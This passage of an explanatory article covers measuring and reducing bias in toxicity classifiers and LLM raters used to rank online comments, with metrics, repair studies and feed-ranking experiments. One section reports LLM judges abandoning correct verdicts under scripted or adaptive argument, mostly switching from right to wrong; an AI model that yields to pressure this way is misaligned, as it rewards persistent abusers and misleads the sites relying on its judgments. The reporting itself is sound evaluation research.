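- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless ones that do. A low value points to false positives.
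- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless ones that don't. A low value points to missed abuse.

Suppose a site sorts ten comments from the lowest toxicity score to the highest:

| Position | Score | Toxic? | Mentions the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.10 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.15 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.20 | No | No |
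| 5 | 0.25 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |

AUC compares each of the three toxic comments with each of the seven harmless ones. Of these 21 pairs, only the comments in seventh and eighth place are in the wrong order.

| Measure | Pairs | In the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21 | 20 | 0.95 |
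| Subgroup | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| BPSN | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| BNSP | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

Both harmless comments that mention the group rank below every other harmless comment, and one ranks below a toxic comment, despite a high overall AUC of 0.95. BPSN AUC reflects the second problem but not the first. If the comment in eighth place scored 0.50 instead of 0.60, it would move up one place and all four AUCs would be 1.00, but the same two comments would still rank lowest among the harmless ones.

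Another of Borkan and colleagues' measures, the negative average equality gap, catches this by comparing harmless comments with each other:

gap = ½ − P(harmless comment without a mention scores higher than harmless comment with one)

The gap is 0 when neither the comments that mention the group nor those that don't tend to score higher. Here it is 0.5, the highest possible value, because the comments that mention the group score higher in all ten pairs. Borkan and colleagues say that a shift in scores too small to mix up toxic and harmless comments may not matter in every use. Such a shift does matter on a page sorted by score, so the gap is the most relevant of these measures for ranking.

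The choice of measure can also change which classifier looks best. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), the models with the best subgroup and BPSN AUC did not have the best equality gap. Both AUCs also rise with general accuracy, so a model can improve on them without treating groups more equally.

All these measures depend on reliable toxicity labels and on knowing which comments mention a group. Borkan and colleagues had people mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 comments, which caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list could miss. The gap is also limited because it measures only how often one comment outscores another, not by how much.

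### Length, proxies and other sites

To test for reliance on length, a developer can group the test comments by word count and compare the error rates across groups. The C3 errors described earlier are a reason to run this test, but it can't prove that length itself causes the errors. Comparing whole datasets gives even weaker evidence. All five services in the 2025 audit were more accurate on Civil Comments, which averages 48 words per comment, than on a set of shorter posts, but the two sets also differ in source and labels.

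Another test is to train a second model on only the suspected proxy, such as the word count or a list of swear words, and compare its accuracy with the full classifier's. On C3, length features alone did as well as BERT. This means the test data can't distinguish a classifier that understands comments from one that only measures their length. To find out whether the full classifier relies on length, the developer still needs edited comments or the paired comparison described earlier.

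Testing on comments from another site can reveal false cues that nobody suspected. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues ran the same services on four datasets, each about half hateful or toxic. The table gives error rates for two of the services.

| Dataset | Perspective, false positives | Perspective, missed | Amazon, false positives | Amazon, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
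| HateXplain (short posts) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| SBIC (stereotypes and implied insults) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| ToxiGen (partly computer-generated) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% |

Perspective flagged about one in thirty harmless comments in Civil Comments, but more than two in five in HateXplain. Jigsaw released Civil Comments and may have trained Perspective on similar material, which would make the first rate misleadingly low. The rates also differ partly because each dataset defines hate or toxicity differently. A site should therefore label a few hundred of its own comments before trusting any of these figures.

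### Adding harmless examples

If a word appears mostly in toxic training comments, the obvious fix is to add harmless text containing it. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which increased their training set by less than 4%. For each affected term and each range of comment lengths, they added enough to bring the toxic share of examples containing the term down to the average for the whole dataset. They checked 1,000 passages, and 99.5% were harmless.

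To check that any improvement came from the choice of passages, the researchers also trained a model with 4,620 random passages. They trained each version ten times.

| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
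| Equality difference, missed toxic sentences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The repair barely reduced accuracy, and it cut the total difference between the terms' false positive rates and the overall rate by 29%. The totals probably cover all ten runs, because a single run has about 50 terms and each can add at most 1, which is too little to reach them. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the repair and 11 after it.

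Jigsaw used the same method in Perspective. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of the toxicity model with the sixth, which included the repair, on template sentences:

| Term | BPSN AUC, before | BPSN AUC, after | Equality gap, before | Equality gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
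| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

For "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian", the repair greatly reduced the overlap between the scores of harmless and toxic sentences, which would help a site that uses a threshold. It did little to correct the ranking of harmless sentences. After the repair, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless one without it in about 97% of pairs. The difference in score may have become much smaller, which would help on a real page, but a site that sorted by score would still have placed most harmless sentences with "gay" below those without it.

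On real comments, the repair worked best for short ones, where the imbalance had been largest. Results changed much less across comments of all lengths, so the repair may not have carried over to longer ones. Results did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no text, such as Black and Asian people. A developer has to know which words cause trouble before this method can help.

Encyclopedia prose also differs from comments in style. A classifier might learn that "gay" is harmless in a formal sentence about history but still treat it as a sign of toxicity in "my gay brother loved this article". Training on harmless comments from the site itself would avoid this problem, but they are harder to find.

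### Editing comments in pairs

People can edit existing comments just enough to change the correct label. The two versions share most of their words, so a classifier has to learn from the few that differ. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* They replaced half of the training set with edited examples for hate speech and film reviews, and a quarter for sexism, while keeping each set the same size.

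They then tested BERT on data from the same source as the training set and on data from elsewhere. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Task | Same source, original training | Same source, edited examples | Other source, original training | Other source, edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
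| Positive or negative opinion | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The edited examples made every classifier worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data, which is consistent with the edits weakening cues specific to the original source. For sexism, the gain was more than three times the loss. For hate speech, the loss was larger, so a site with plenty of its own labelled comments might be better off without the edits.

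Some edits could also strengthen the wrong cue. In one pair, the hateful version calls immigrants the opposite of hard work, and the harmless version says the same about "my brother". The labels are correct, because insulting a brother isn't hate speech. But the versions differ only in whom they insult, so the classifier may learn to treat the word "immigrants" itself as a sign of hate. Training data with such pairs should also include harmless sentences about immigrants. The F1 score can't be used to detect this problem, because it combines false positives with missed hate speech.

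### Limiting the effect of one word

A developer could also control directly how much a word changes the score. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, argue that the right amount is often more than zero. They estimate how much a word changes the correct label when the rest of the text stays the same, and then train the classifier to match that effect. One way is to add a penalty during training:

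training penalty = usual penalty + λ × (effect of the word on the score − target effect)²

A higher λ forces the classifier closer to the target. In their experiments, the researchers used a related method that was easier to train. They added copies of the training comments with the word inserted or removed, and chose the labels to match the estimated effect.

They tested it on the word "kill", using Civil Comments selected to strengthen the word's link with toxicity. The table compares it with other repairs by the share of comments that BERT classified correctly.

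| Method | Harmless, with "kill" | Toxic, with "kill" | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.8% | 96.7% | 79.4% |
| Effect matched to the estimate | 10.1% | 95.7% | 79.7% |
| Effect set to zero | 11.6% | 94.3% | 78.9% |
| Word hidden from the classifier | 15.2% | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| Balanced selection of training comments | 28.3% | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Training focused on the worst group | 44.9% | 71.9% | 73.2% |

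Matching the estimated effect of the word "kill" kept overall accuracy but still left about 90% of the harmless comments containing it misclassified. The repairs that helped those comments most also made the classifier miss far more toxic ones. Hiding the word wasn't enough either, probably because other violent words in the same comments give the same false cue.

Training a classifier to match a word's estimated effect on the labels can also preserve bias in those labels. Bansal and Sharma estimated that "gay" raises the probability of a toxic label in Civil Comments by 22 percentage points, compared with 15 for "racist". They suggest that the figure for "gay" may reflect biased raters. A classifier trained to match that figure would keep the bias, so a target effect of zero is safer for identity words.

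### Repairs that move the error

In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several repairs using the ten patterns that UNMASK had found in Civil Comments. The most successful one retrained only the network's final layer, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without each pattern. For BERT, they used only the nine patterns that still had an effect in the stricter test.

The repair raised BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, or about 160 more errors in every 10,000 comments. The repair matched an earlier one that needed people to mark the identities in each comment. It was no better than ordinary training at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so a developer can't assume that a repair will work as well on other tasks.

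Another repair pairs the main model with a simple one that sees only the suspected cues, so that the main model learns what those cues can't explain. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with UNMASK's patterns and with a list made up entirely of insults. With UNMASK's patterns, the classifier produced fewer false positives on harmless comments about each of the eight identity groups but missed more toxic ones. A newspaper whose moderators can catch the missed abuse might accept that trade-off, but an unmoderated forum probably shouldn't.

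### Dialect and context

Balancing the training data won't help when the labels are wrong. Sap and colleagues found that telling raters about a tweet's dialect made them less likely to call African American English offensive. Relabelling with raters who know the dialect should therefore reduce false positives. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so their experiment doesn't show how large the reduction would be.

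In *Redefining Toxicity*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) studied comments on r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a Reddit community whose rules encourage African American English. They measured a comment's toxicity by the share of replies that reacted negatively, and called it toxic if at least half did. To choose a language model to judge the replies, they recruited Black American annotators and used the four most reliable annotators' labels for 273 replies.

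They then trained a version of Llama 3 on the community's discussions to predict how members would reply to a new comment. The method's F1 for toxic comments was 0.69, compared with 0.33 for both Perspective and Detoxify. F1 fell to 0.27 without the community training and to 0.42 without the predicted replies, so the large improvement depended on combining the two.

The comparison puts the older classifiers at a disadvantage, because Jigsaw and Unitary did not design them to predict negative replies. A polite comment with an unpopular opinion can attract many negative replies. A site that ranked comments by this measure might therefore stop demoting friendly slang but start demoting constructive disagreement. Berezin and colleagues advise against suppressing a comment just because it scores high.

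### Safer ranking rules

Many sites can't retrain their classifier, but they can change how they use its scores. The easiest change is to drop weak attributes. Suppose moderators check 1,000 comments and find 31 that only the flirtation score would push down. One is a pickup line and the other 30 are good comments. The site should drop the attribute, even if it sometimes works. Sites should judge an attribute by the good and bad comments that only it would penalise, because its overall accuracy includes comments that other attributes would catch anyway.

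A site can also ignore low toxicity scores and cap the penalty for high ones:

penalty = the smaller of 0.3 and (t − 0.5), or 0 if t is below 0.5

Under this rule, neither "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment", which scored 0.32, nor the "French man" version, which scored 0.03, gets a penalty. The cap helps comments with strong swear words. The reasoned comment about the bus timetable, which scored 0.8 for constructiveness and 0.9 for toxicity, now totals 0.5 and ranks above the bland one at 0.3. If the site uses several unwanted attributes, the cap should apply to their combined penalty, so that the site doesn't penalize one swear word three times.

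The same rule would give 0.5 to the equally well-reasoned comment that abuses the bus driver. People can tell the two comments apart, so the site should send comments that score high for both constructiveness and toxicity to a moderator. At the rates in the earlier Globe and Mail ratings, a site with 10,000 comments a day would have about 960 constructive comments to review if it included mild toxicity, or about 100 if it didn't, plus any that the classifiers queued by mistake.

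Some moderation systems send human reviewers only the comments that score close to the threshold. This saves time but misses the false positives with the highest scores. "This is fucking awesome" scored 0.98, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would treat it as clearly toxic and not send it for review.

A review queue for comments that score high on both toxicity and constructiveness can also miss constructive comments, such as a short factual correction that gets a low constructiveness score. To find these, the site can regularly run the blind audit of down-ranked comments suggested earlier and include comments that a low constructiveness score moved down. If 10% of a sample of 400 are constructive, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

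A general sample would contain too few comments about any one group. If 5% of a 400-comment sample mentions a particular religion, that is only 20 comments, and the margin of error could exceed 20 percentage points. The site should therefore sample comments about each group separately, and do the same for very short comments. It should repeat the audit whenever the classifier changes, and on a fixed schedule if the provider doesn't announce changes.

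## Language models as raters of toxicity and constructiveness

A site that uses an LLM rater can change what counts as toxic by rewriting the rater's instructions. A forum that welcomes friendly swearing, for example, can say so in the instructions. Making the same change to an older classifier such as Detoxify would require new labels and more training. Tests published in 2026 show that LLM raters follow such instructions only partly and rely on some false cues of their own.

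### How an LLM rater works

The site sends the model a written policy, a comment and a list of permitted answers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI, used Perspective's definition of toxicity and added rules for borderline cases, such as treating strong criticism as non-toxic by default. For each post, the model returned a 1 or a 0 for toxicity and a letter for the target of any attack.

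A site that sorts comments needs finer scores. It can ask for a rating from 0 to 100, or it can use the numbers, called logits, that a language model calculates for every possible next word. If the logits for "Yes, this breaks the policy" and "No" are a and b, the score is:

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Logits of 2 and 1 give a score of 0.73. The score measures how strongly the model favours "Yes", which may differ from the share of readers who would agree. A site should therefore check it against human judgments, as it would a Perspective score.

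LLM raters differ from fixed moderation endpoints and guard models mainly in who controls the definition. A fixed moderation endpoint is a service whose provider chooses the categories. Guard models are language models trained further to detect harmful text, mostly in conversations with chatbots. Anyone can download the guard models in the table.

| System | Definition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Thirteen categories fixed by OpenAI | A score for each category |
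| WildGuard (guard model) | Learned in training | Yes-or-no answers without a category |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | A list of 14 hazards in the prompt | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a category |
| ShieldGemma (guard model) | A policy in the prompt | A probability, from the formula above |
| General language model | Whatever the site writes | Whatever the site requests |

Some newer guard models are more flexible. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes one that lets an operator choose the categories and the threshold with every request. The games platform Roblox trained a model on more than 384,000 policy instructions with varying categories. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model reached an F1 of 0.92 on one set of chatbot prompts, against 0.75 for Llama Guard 3. Other guard models listed in *PolicyMem* (2026) write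 out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Good results on chatbot prompts may not carry over to comment sections, where people mostly argue with each other.

### Detailed policies and fewer flags

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul et al., 2026) tested general models on posts from Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 random posts according to Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% to be violations. The models received either one-line definitions of each label or more detailed versions of the policy, up to about 3,000 words long. The detailed versions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

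The table gives results with the full policy.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The best model's F1 was nearly three times that of Bluesky's own system, but it also produced false positives, while Bluesky's system produced none in this sample. Of the posts each model flagged, 45% of Gemini's and 69% of GPT-5.6's were acceptable, but these errors affected only roughly 1.5% and 3.6% of all acceptable posts. The sample contained only about 27 violations, and Bluesky's policy also covers nudity and violent images, so the figures are a rough guide to how the models would handle rude text.

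Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general model Meta built it on scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. Its extra training seems to have limited it to its original categories.

A long policy also leaves room for interpretation. When Majumdar and colleagues had models cite the rules behind their decisions, Gemma 4 cited only half of the 177 rules. In one common type of disagreement, Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" and cited the definition of rudeness, while another open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, labelled it safe and cited the exceptions. These cases matter most to a site that wants to keep blunt but useful comments.

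### The word "you"

The largest of these tests, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026), found a false cue that affects replies. It compared seven language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold. Two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same question as the human raters. Haiku flagged 22% of the comments, and Sonnet, which rated a 5% sample, flagged 27%.

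On that sample, Haiku matched the human majority on about 80% of comments, but two raters who flagged comments at random, at the same rates as Haiku and the human majority, would match on about 73.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was only 0.24. A single human rater, compared with the majority of the others, reached a kappa of 0.43. Only about 22% of the comments that Haiku flagged were toxic according to the human majority.

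Many of the false positives contained "you" or "your". Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but did not flag the same sentence when "they" replaced "you". The table shows how often each rater flagged comments that the human majority considered non-toxic.

| Rater | No "you" or "your" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
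| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Detoxify has an advantage here because Yue and Vance set its threshold so that it flagged only as many comments as the human majority did. When they limited the language models to the same number of flags, all seven still flagged comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as comments with none, compared with 3.2 times for Detoxify. Detoxify therefore has a similar weakness, but at its usual settings it wrongly flags far fewer comments. Comment length does not explain the result, since Haiku's errors rose with each "you" within all five length ranges.

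Some of the human labels are unconvincing. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, although most people would recognise it as an insult. Haiku flagged it, but not when the researchers changed "you" to "they". An insult may well be more likely to drive someone away when it is addressed to them, so part of Haiku's response to "you" is defensible. But that can't explain most of the errors. Among comments in which no rater had found any toxicity or insult, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without "you" and 42.9% of those that used it at least four times.

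On a site that ranks comments, people who reply to someone are most at risk of being wrongly rated as toxic. Many sites want to encourage replies such as "You may be right about the budget, but your figures leave out maintenance."

### Wrong conclusions about long threads

The same cue can mislead researchers who study how conversations develop. Of the non-toxic comments that start a thread, 23% contain "you" or a related word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. A model that wrongly flags comments for containing "you" will therefore flag a larger share of comments deeper in a thread, even if people are no ruder there.

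Yue and Vance show with a small example how few errors this takes. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. A model catches 80% of them, and it wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level below. At depth d it flags:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × (0.05 + 0.01d) = 0.125 + 0.009d

The model's estimated rise in toxicity is 0.9 percentage points per level, but the true figure is zero. The model's kappa is 0.58, higher than that of any language model in the study.

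The real comments showed a very similar pattern. Toxicity fell by 0.12 points with each level of reply according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 according to Haiku's. Errors unrelated to reply depth would have weakened the true trend to about −0.06, not reversed it. Rewriting every "you" in the 5% sample in the third person removed two thirds of the difference between Haiku's trend and the human one.

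Haiku also misjudged which sites were more toxic. The human labels put 74 pairs of news sites in a clear order, and Haiku reversed 16 of them. Three classifiers reversed at most one, which is unsurprising because they were trained partly on these raters' labels.

Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the false trend steeper, and so did letting it reason at length before answering. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt slightly improved agreement with human labels (kappa) but also worsened the trend, so a developer who chose a prompt by kappa would have picked one with a worse false trend.

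Yue and Vance propose using the model to decide which comments people should label, and then using those labels to correct the model's estimate. In their simulations, about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. This method corrects an average over many comments but not the score of any particular comment, so a site that ranks comments would still be using uncorrected scores.

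### Strong criticism in AI communities

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues found a different weakness using posts from 25 Reddit communities that discuss AI. Three researchers labelled 766 posts, about half from general communities such as r/ChatGPT and the rest from communities that support, oppose or debate AI. The researchers then tested eight language models on these posts and chose GPT-5.4-mini, which agreed best with the human labels (kappa 0.72).

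In the general communities, GPT-5.4-mini flagged 12 posts (3.1%), while people had labelled 7 (1.8%) toxic. The error counts imply that the model flagged 5 of the 7 toxic posts and 7 non-toxic ones, so more than half of its flags were wrong. In the more heated communities, 25 of its 108 flags were wrong. Precision was much higher there because toxic posts were more common, as in the base rate example at the start.

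The model's 32 false positives across both groups were:

| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Criticism of AI products or companies with swearing or strong words | 13 |
| Disagreement with the other side, without insults | 9 |
| Jokes, satire, quotations or remarks about the writer themselves | 7 |
| Reports of harassment by the other side | 3 |

Two thirds of these posts expressed criticism or disagreement, although the model was instructed to treat strong criticism as non-toxic by default. The last row resembles Perspective's trouble with people who repeat abuse to report it. The model also missed 24 toxic posts, ten of which were sarcastic or mildly derisive. Difficulty with such posts is another known weakness.

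The choice of model mattered as much as the policy. People had labelled 112 of the 766 posts toxic. With the same instructions, GPT-5-mini caught 98% of these, but half of its flags were wrong. GLM-4-32B caught only 38%, with 73% of its flags correct. These rates imply that GPT-5-mini flagged about 220 posts and GLM-4-32B about 58.

### Reclaimed slurs, dialect and counterspeech

Explaining in a written policy that people sometimes use slurs for themselves does not seem to help much. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general models, three guard models and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the targeted community had judged each use as reclaimed or hateful.

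No system reliably agreed with the community's judgments, and systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general ones. All of them performed worst on language reclaimed by Black communities, which suggests that newer systems still have some of the older classifiers' trouble with African American English. Extra instructions affected only the systems that had the policy in their prompt, and adding definitions of reclaimed and hateful use changed those systems' explanations more than their decisions.

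The test put the models at a disadvantage because the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, whereas the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The comparison between systems is also rough because Chance and Chang counted any "unsafe" label from Llama Guard as labeling the slur hateful, even though the model might have flagged something else in the post. The general models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

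*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), an earlier study of the same posts, examined where Perspective's identity attack score differed most from the community's judgments. Some posts repeated a slur or combined several, which raised the score even when the writer was quoting abuse or using the words affectionately. In another post, the apparent slur was British slang for a cigarette. A language model should easily recognise that meaning, because the rest of the sentence usually makes it clear, but affectionate use is harder to recognise without knowing who is speaking.

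LLM raters have a clearer advantage on counterspeech. In the study of expert replies described earlier, GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer than half as many replies as Perspective's toxicity attribute did. Newer models still make this error, as with the three harassment reports that GPT-5.4-mini flagged.

### Conversation and constructive speech

An LLM rater can read the comment that someone is answering, which Perspective could not. On about 9,900 replies from Civil Comments, human raters who saw only the reply called 7.2% toxic, while those who also saw the previous comment called 1.2% toxic. Many replies that look hostile alone are apparently reasonable answers. But Haiku did not use this context as people do. When Yue and Vance showed it the previous comment, the false rise in toxicity among replies became larger.

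Context also added little in a November 2026 study of smaller models. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, collected 7,388 pairs of posts and replies in English and Danish. Annotators labeled each reply for hate, constructiveness and agreement with the post, and a reply could be both hateful and constructive. The researchers trained four language models on these labels, once with the reply alone and once with both texts.

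| Best model's F1 | Reply only | With the previous post |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive replies | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hateful replies | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Agreement | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average over all labels | 0.816 | 0.820 |

An improvement of 0.004 could easily be due to chance, because the researchers measured it on only a fifth of the pairs. One of the other models did worse with context. The average also makes detection look easier than it is, since most replies are neither hateful nor constructive and the models recognise these replies well.

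Labelling toxicity and constructiveness separately would let a site pick out the rude but useful comments that, as suggested earlier, a moderator should see. But Dencker and colleagues use "constructive" in a narrower sense than news sites usually do: replies that defend a victim, object to hostility, call for a better debate or offer reasoned criticism. A helpful suggestion about a bus timetable might not qualify. An LLM rater could work from a site's own definition without new training data, but people would still disagree about which comments met it. On the English tweets, annotators' agreement about constructiveness was only 0.45 (Krippendorff's alpha).

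### Rewording and pressure

Even with a fixed policy, a model may change its verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on 14 rating tasks, including toxicity. The researchers repeated questions, added a string of random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. Averaged over these changes, each model reversed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

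They then argued with the models. Some challenges were scripted, such as expressing mild doubt or claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest test, another language model wrote new arguments for up to ten rounds. Under scripted pressure, the models changed 25 to 71% of their verdicts, and against the adaptive opponent 62 to 91%. Toxicity was one of the more stable tasks:

| Challenge | Yes-or-no toxicity verdicts changed | Ratings from 1 to 5 changed |
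|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| Claim that other reviewers disagree | 25.1% | 19.3% |
| Adaptive opponent | 68.6% | 62.4% |

The five-point scale looks steadier partly because the researchers generally counted only moves of two points or more. A move from 4 to 3 did not count, but it would change a comment's place on a sorted page. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult items. On an ordinary sample from one of the other tasks, scripted pressure changed fewer verdicts, but the adaptive opponent succeeded about as often as before.

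A site that rates each comment once needs to worry mainly about the 2 to 9%. Pressure matters if writers can appeal to the model. Where the correct answer was known, 70% of the changes that the adaptive opponent achieved were from right to wrong, so a persistent writer of abuse could benefit more than someone with a fair complaint. For that reason, appeals should go to a person. In the study, models changed their verdicts most often on items about which the nine had initially disagreed, so a site could find doubtful comments in advance by having two or three models rate each comment and sending disagreements to a moderator.

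### Model versions and price

A site that rents a model also depends on the provider's updates, as Perspective's users did. Even without an announced update, the results can vary slightly. When Yue and Vance reran Haiku on the 5% sample, 2.4% of the comments received a different label. Prompts change too, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

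Price is a bigger change, since Perspective was free. Rating the 4,000 Bluesky posts with Gemini 3.5 cost between $26 and $49, depending on the length of the policy. A newspaper with 10,000 comments a day would therefore pay about $65 to $120 daily, though text-only comments should cost less, since many of the Bluesky posts included images. Rating Perspective's 500 million daily requests at the higher rate would cost about $6 million a day. Gemma 4, which a site can run itself, processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy, or 10,000 in about three and a half hours.

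Dencker and colleagues argue that small specialised models will therefore remain useful, because they are fast and run on ordinary computers. A site could also combine the two. In the example at the start, sending only the 875 flagged comments to an LLM rater would cut the daily bill to about $6 to $11 and could correct many of the 475 false positives. It would not catch the 100 toxic comments that the classifier missed, or help harmless comments that rank too low without being flagged.

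## What ranking by these scores does to readers

A classifier can agree with human judges even if ranking by its scores doesn't make a page better for readers. To measure the effect on readers, researchers have changed the order of posts and then surveyed readers or recorded how long they stayed. Most of these experiments used browser extensions, which rearrange or hide posts only on the participant's own screen.

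### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report one of the largest of these experiments. They studied 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent about the first 50 posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered version. A control group kept each platform's own order, and everyone else got one of five rankings:

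| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by six bridging attributes |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted scores for toxicity and other unwanted attributes |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts that GPT-4o judged to contradict political stereotypes |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an LLM rater expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
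| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

The first two rankings used Perspective's attributes and some unreleased Jigsaw classifiers. Jigsaw staff built these rankings, and the company paid part of their cost. Both are weighted sums of the kind described earlier:

| Attributes | Weight of each in Uprank Bridging | Weight of each in Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
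|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect, curiosity | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Fearmongering, stereotyping | 0 | −1/6 |
| Scapegoating, moral outrage, alienation | 0 | −1/18 |
| Toxicity, insult, identity attack, threat | 0 | −1/8 |

Scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation have small weights because their scores rose and fell together, and the researchers did not want to count nearly the same thing three times.

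The table omits the profanity, sexually explicit and flirtation scores, which the researchers had planned to penalise but dropped because they "exhibited too many false positives on actually constructive content". They also dropped severe toxicity, which was almost identical to toxicity, and removed nuance from both rankings because it mostly reflected comment length.

This is better evidence about the flirtation and sexually explicit attributes than the isolated texts discussed earlier, because it comes from a team that included the classifiers' developers and was preparing to use the scores on real feeds. But the researchers give no error rates or examples for the three attributes, so it is unclear how many good posts they would have pushed down or whether all three were equally bad.

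Dropping the profanity score did not stop the ranking from penalising swear words, because they also raise the toxicity score. But the penalty was fairly small. A toxicity score of 0.9 lowers a comment's ranking score by 0.11 points, which a reasoning score of 0.7 offsets. In the earlier bus timetable example, where the site subtracted toxicity from constructiveness, the same toxicity score lowered the ranking score by 0.9 points.

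Penalising moral outrage can push down useful comments even when the classifier scores them correctly. Jigsaw defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration towards people who seem to violate the writer's values. A comment that angrily accuses a minister of fraud, and supports the accusation with evidence, fits this definition, so it would correctly get a high score and be ranked lower.

Both rankings moved posts by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. Neither removed posts or moved them out of the batch they arrived in, so a participant who scrolled through the whole batch would still have seen a wrongly demoted post.

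### Small changes in polarization

The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other party. The researchers measured it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and by asking how comfortable people were having friends in each party. They also asked about good and bad experiences on each platform and recorded how much time participants spent there.

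In the table, polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and the last three columns are in minutes per day. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
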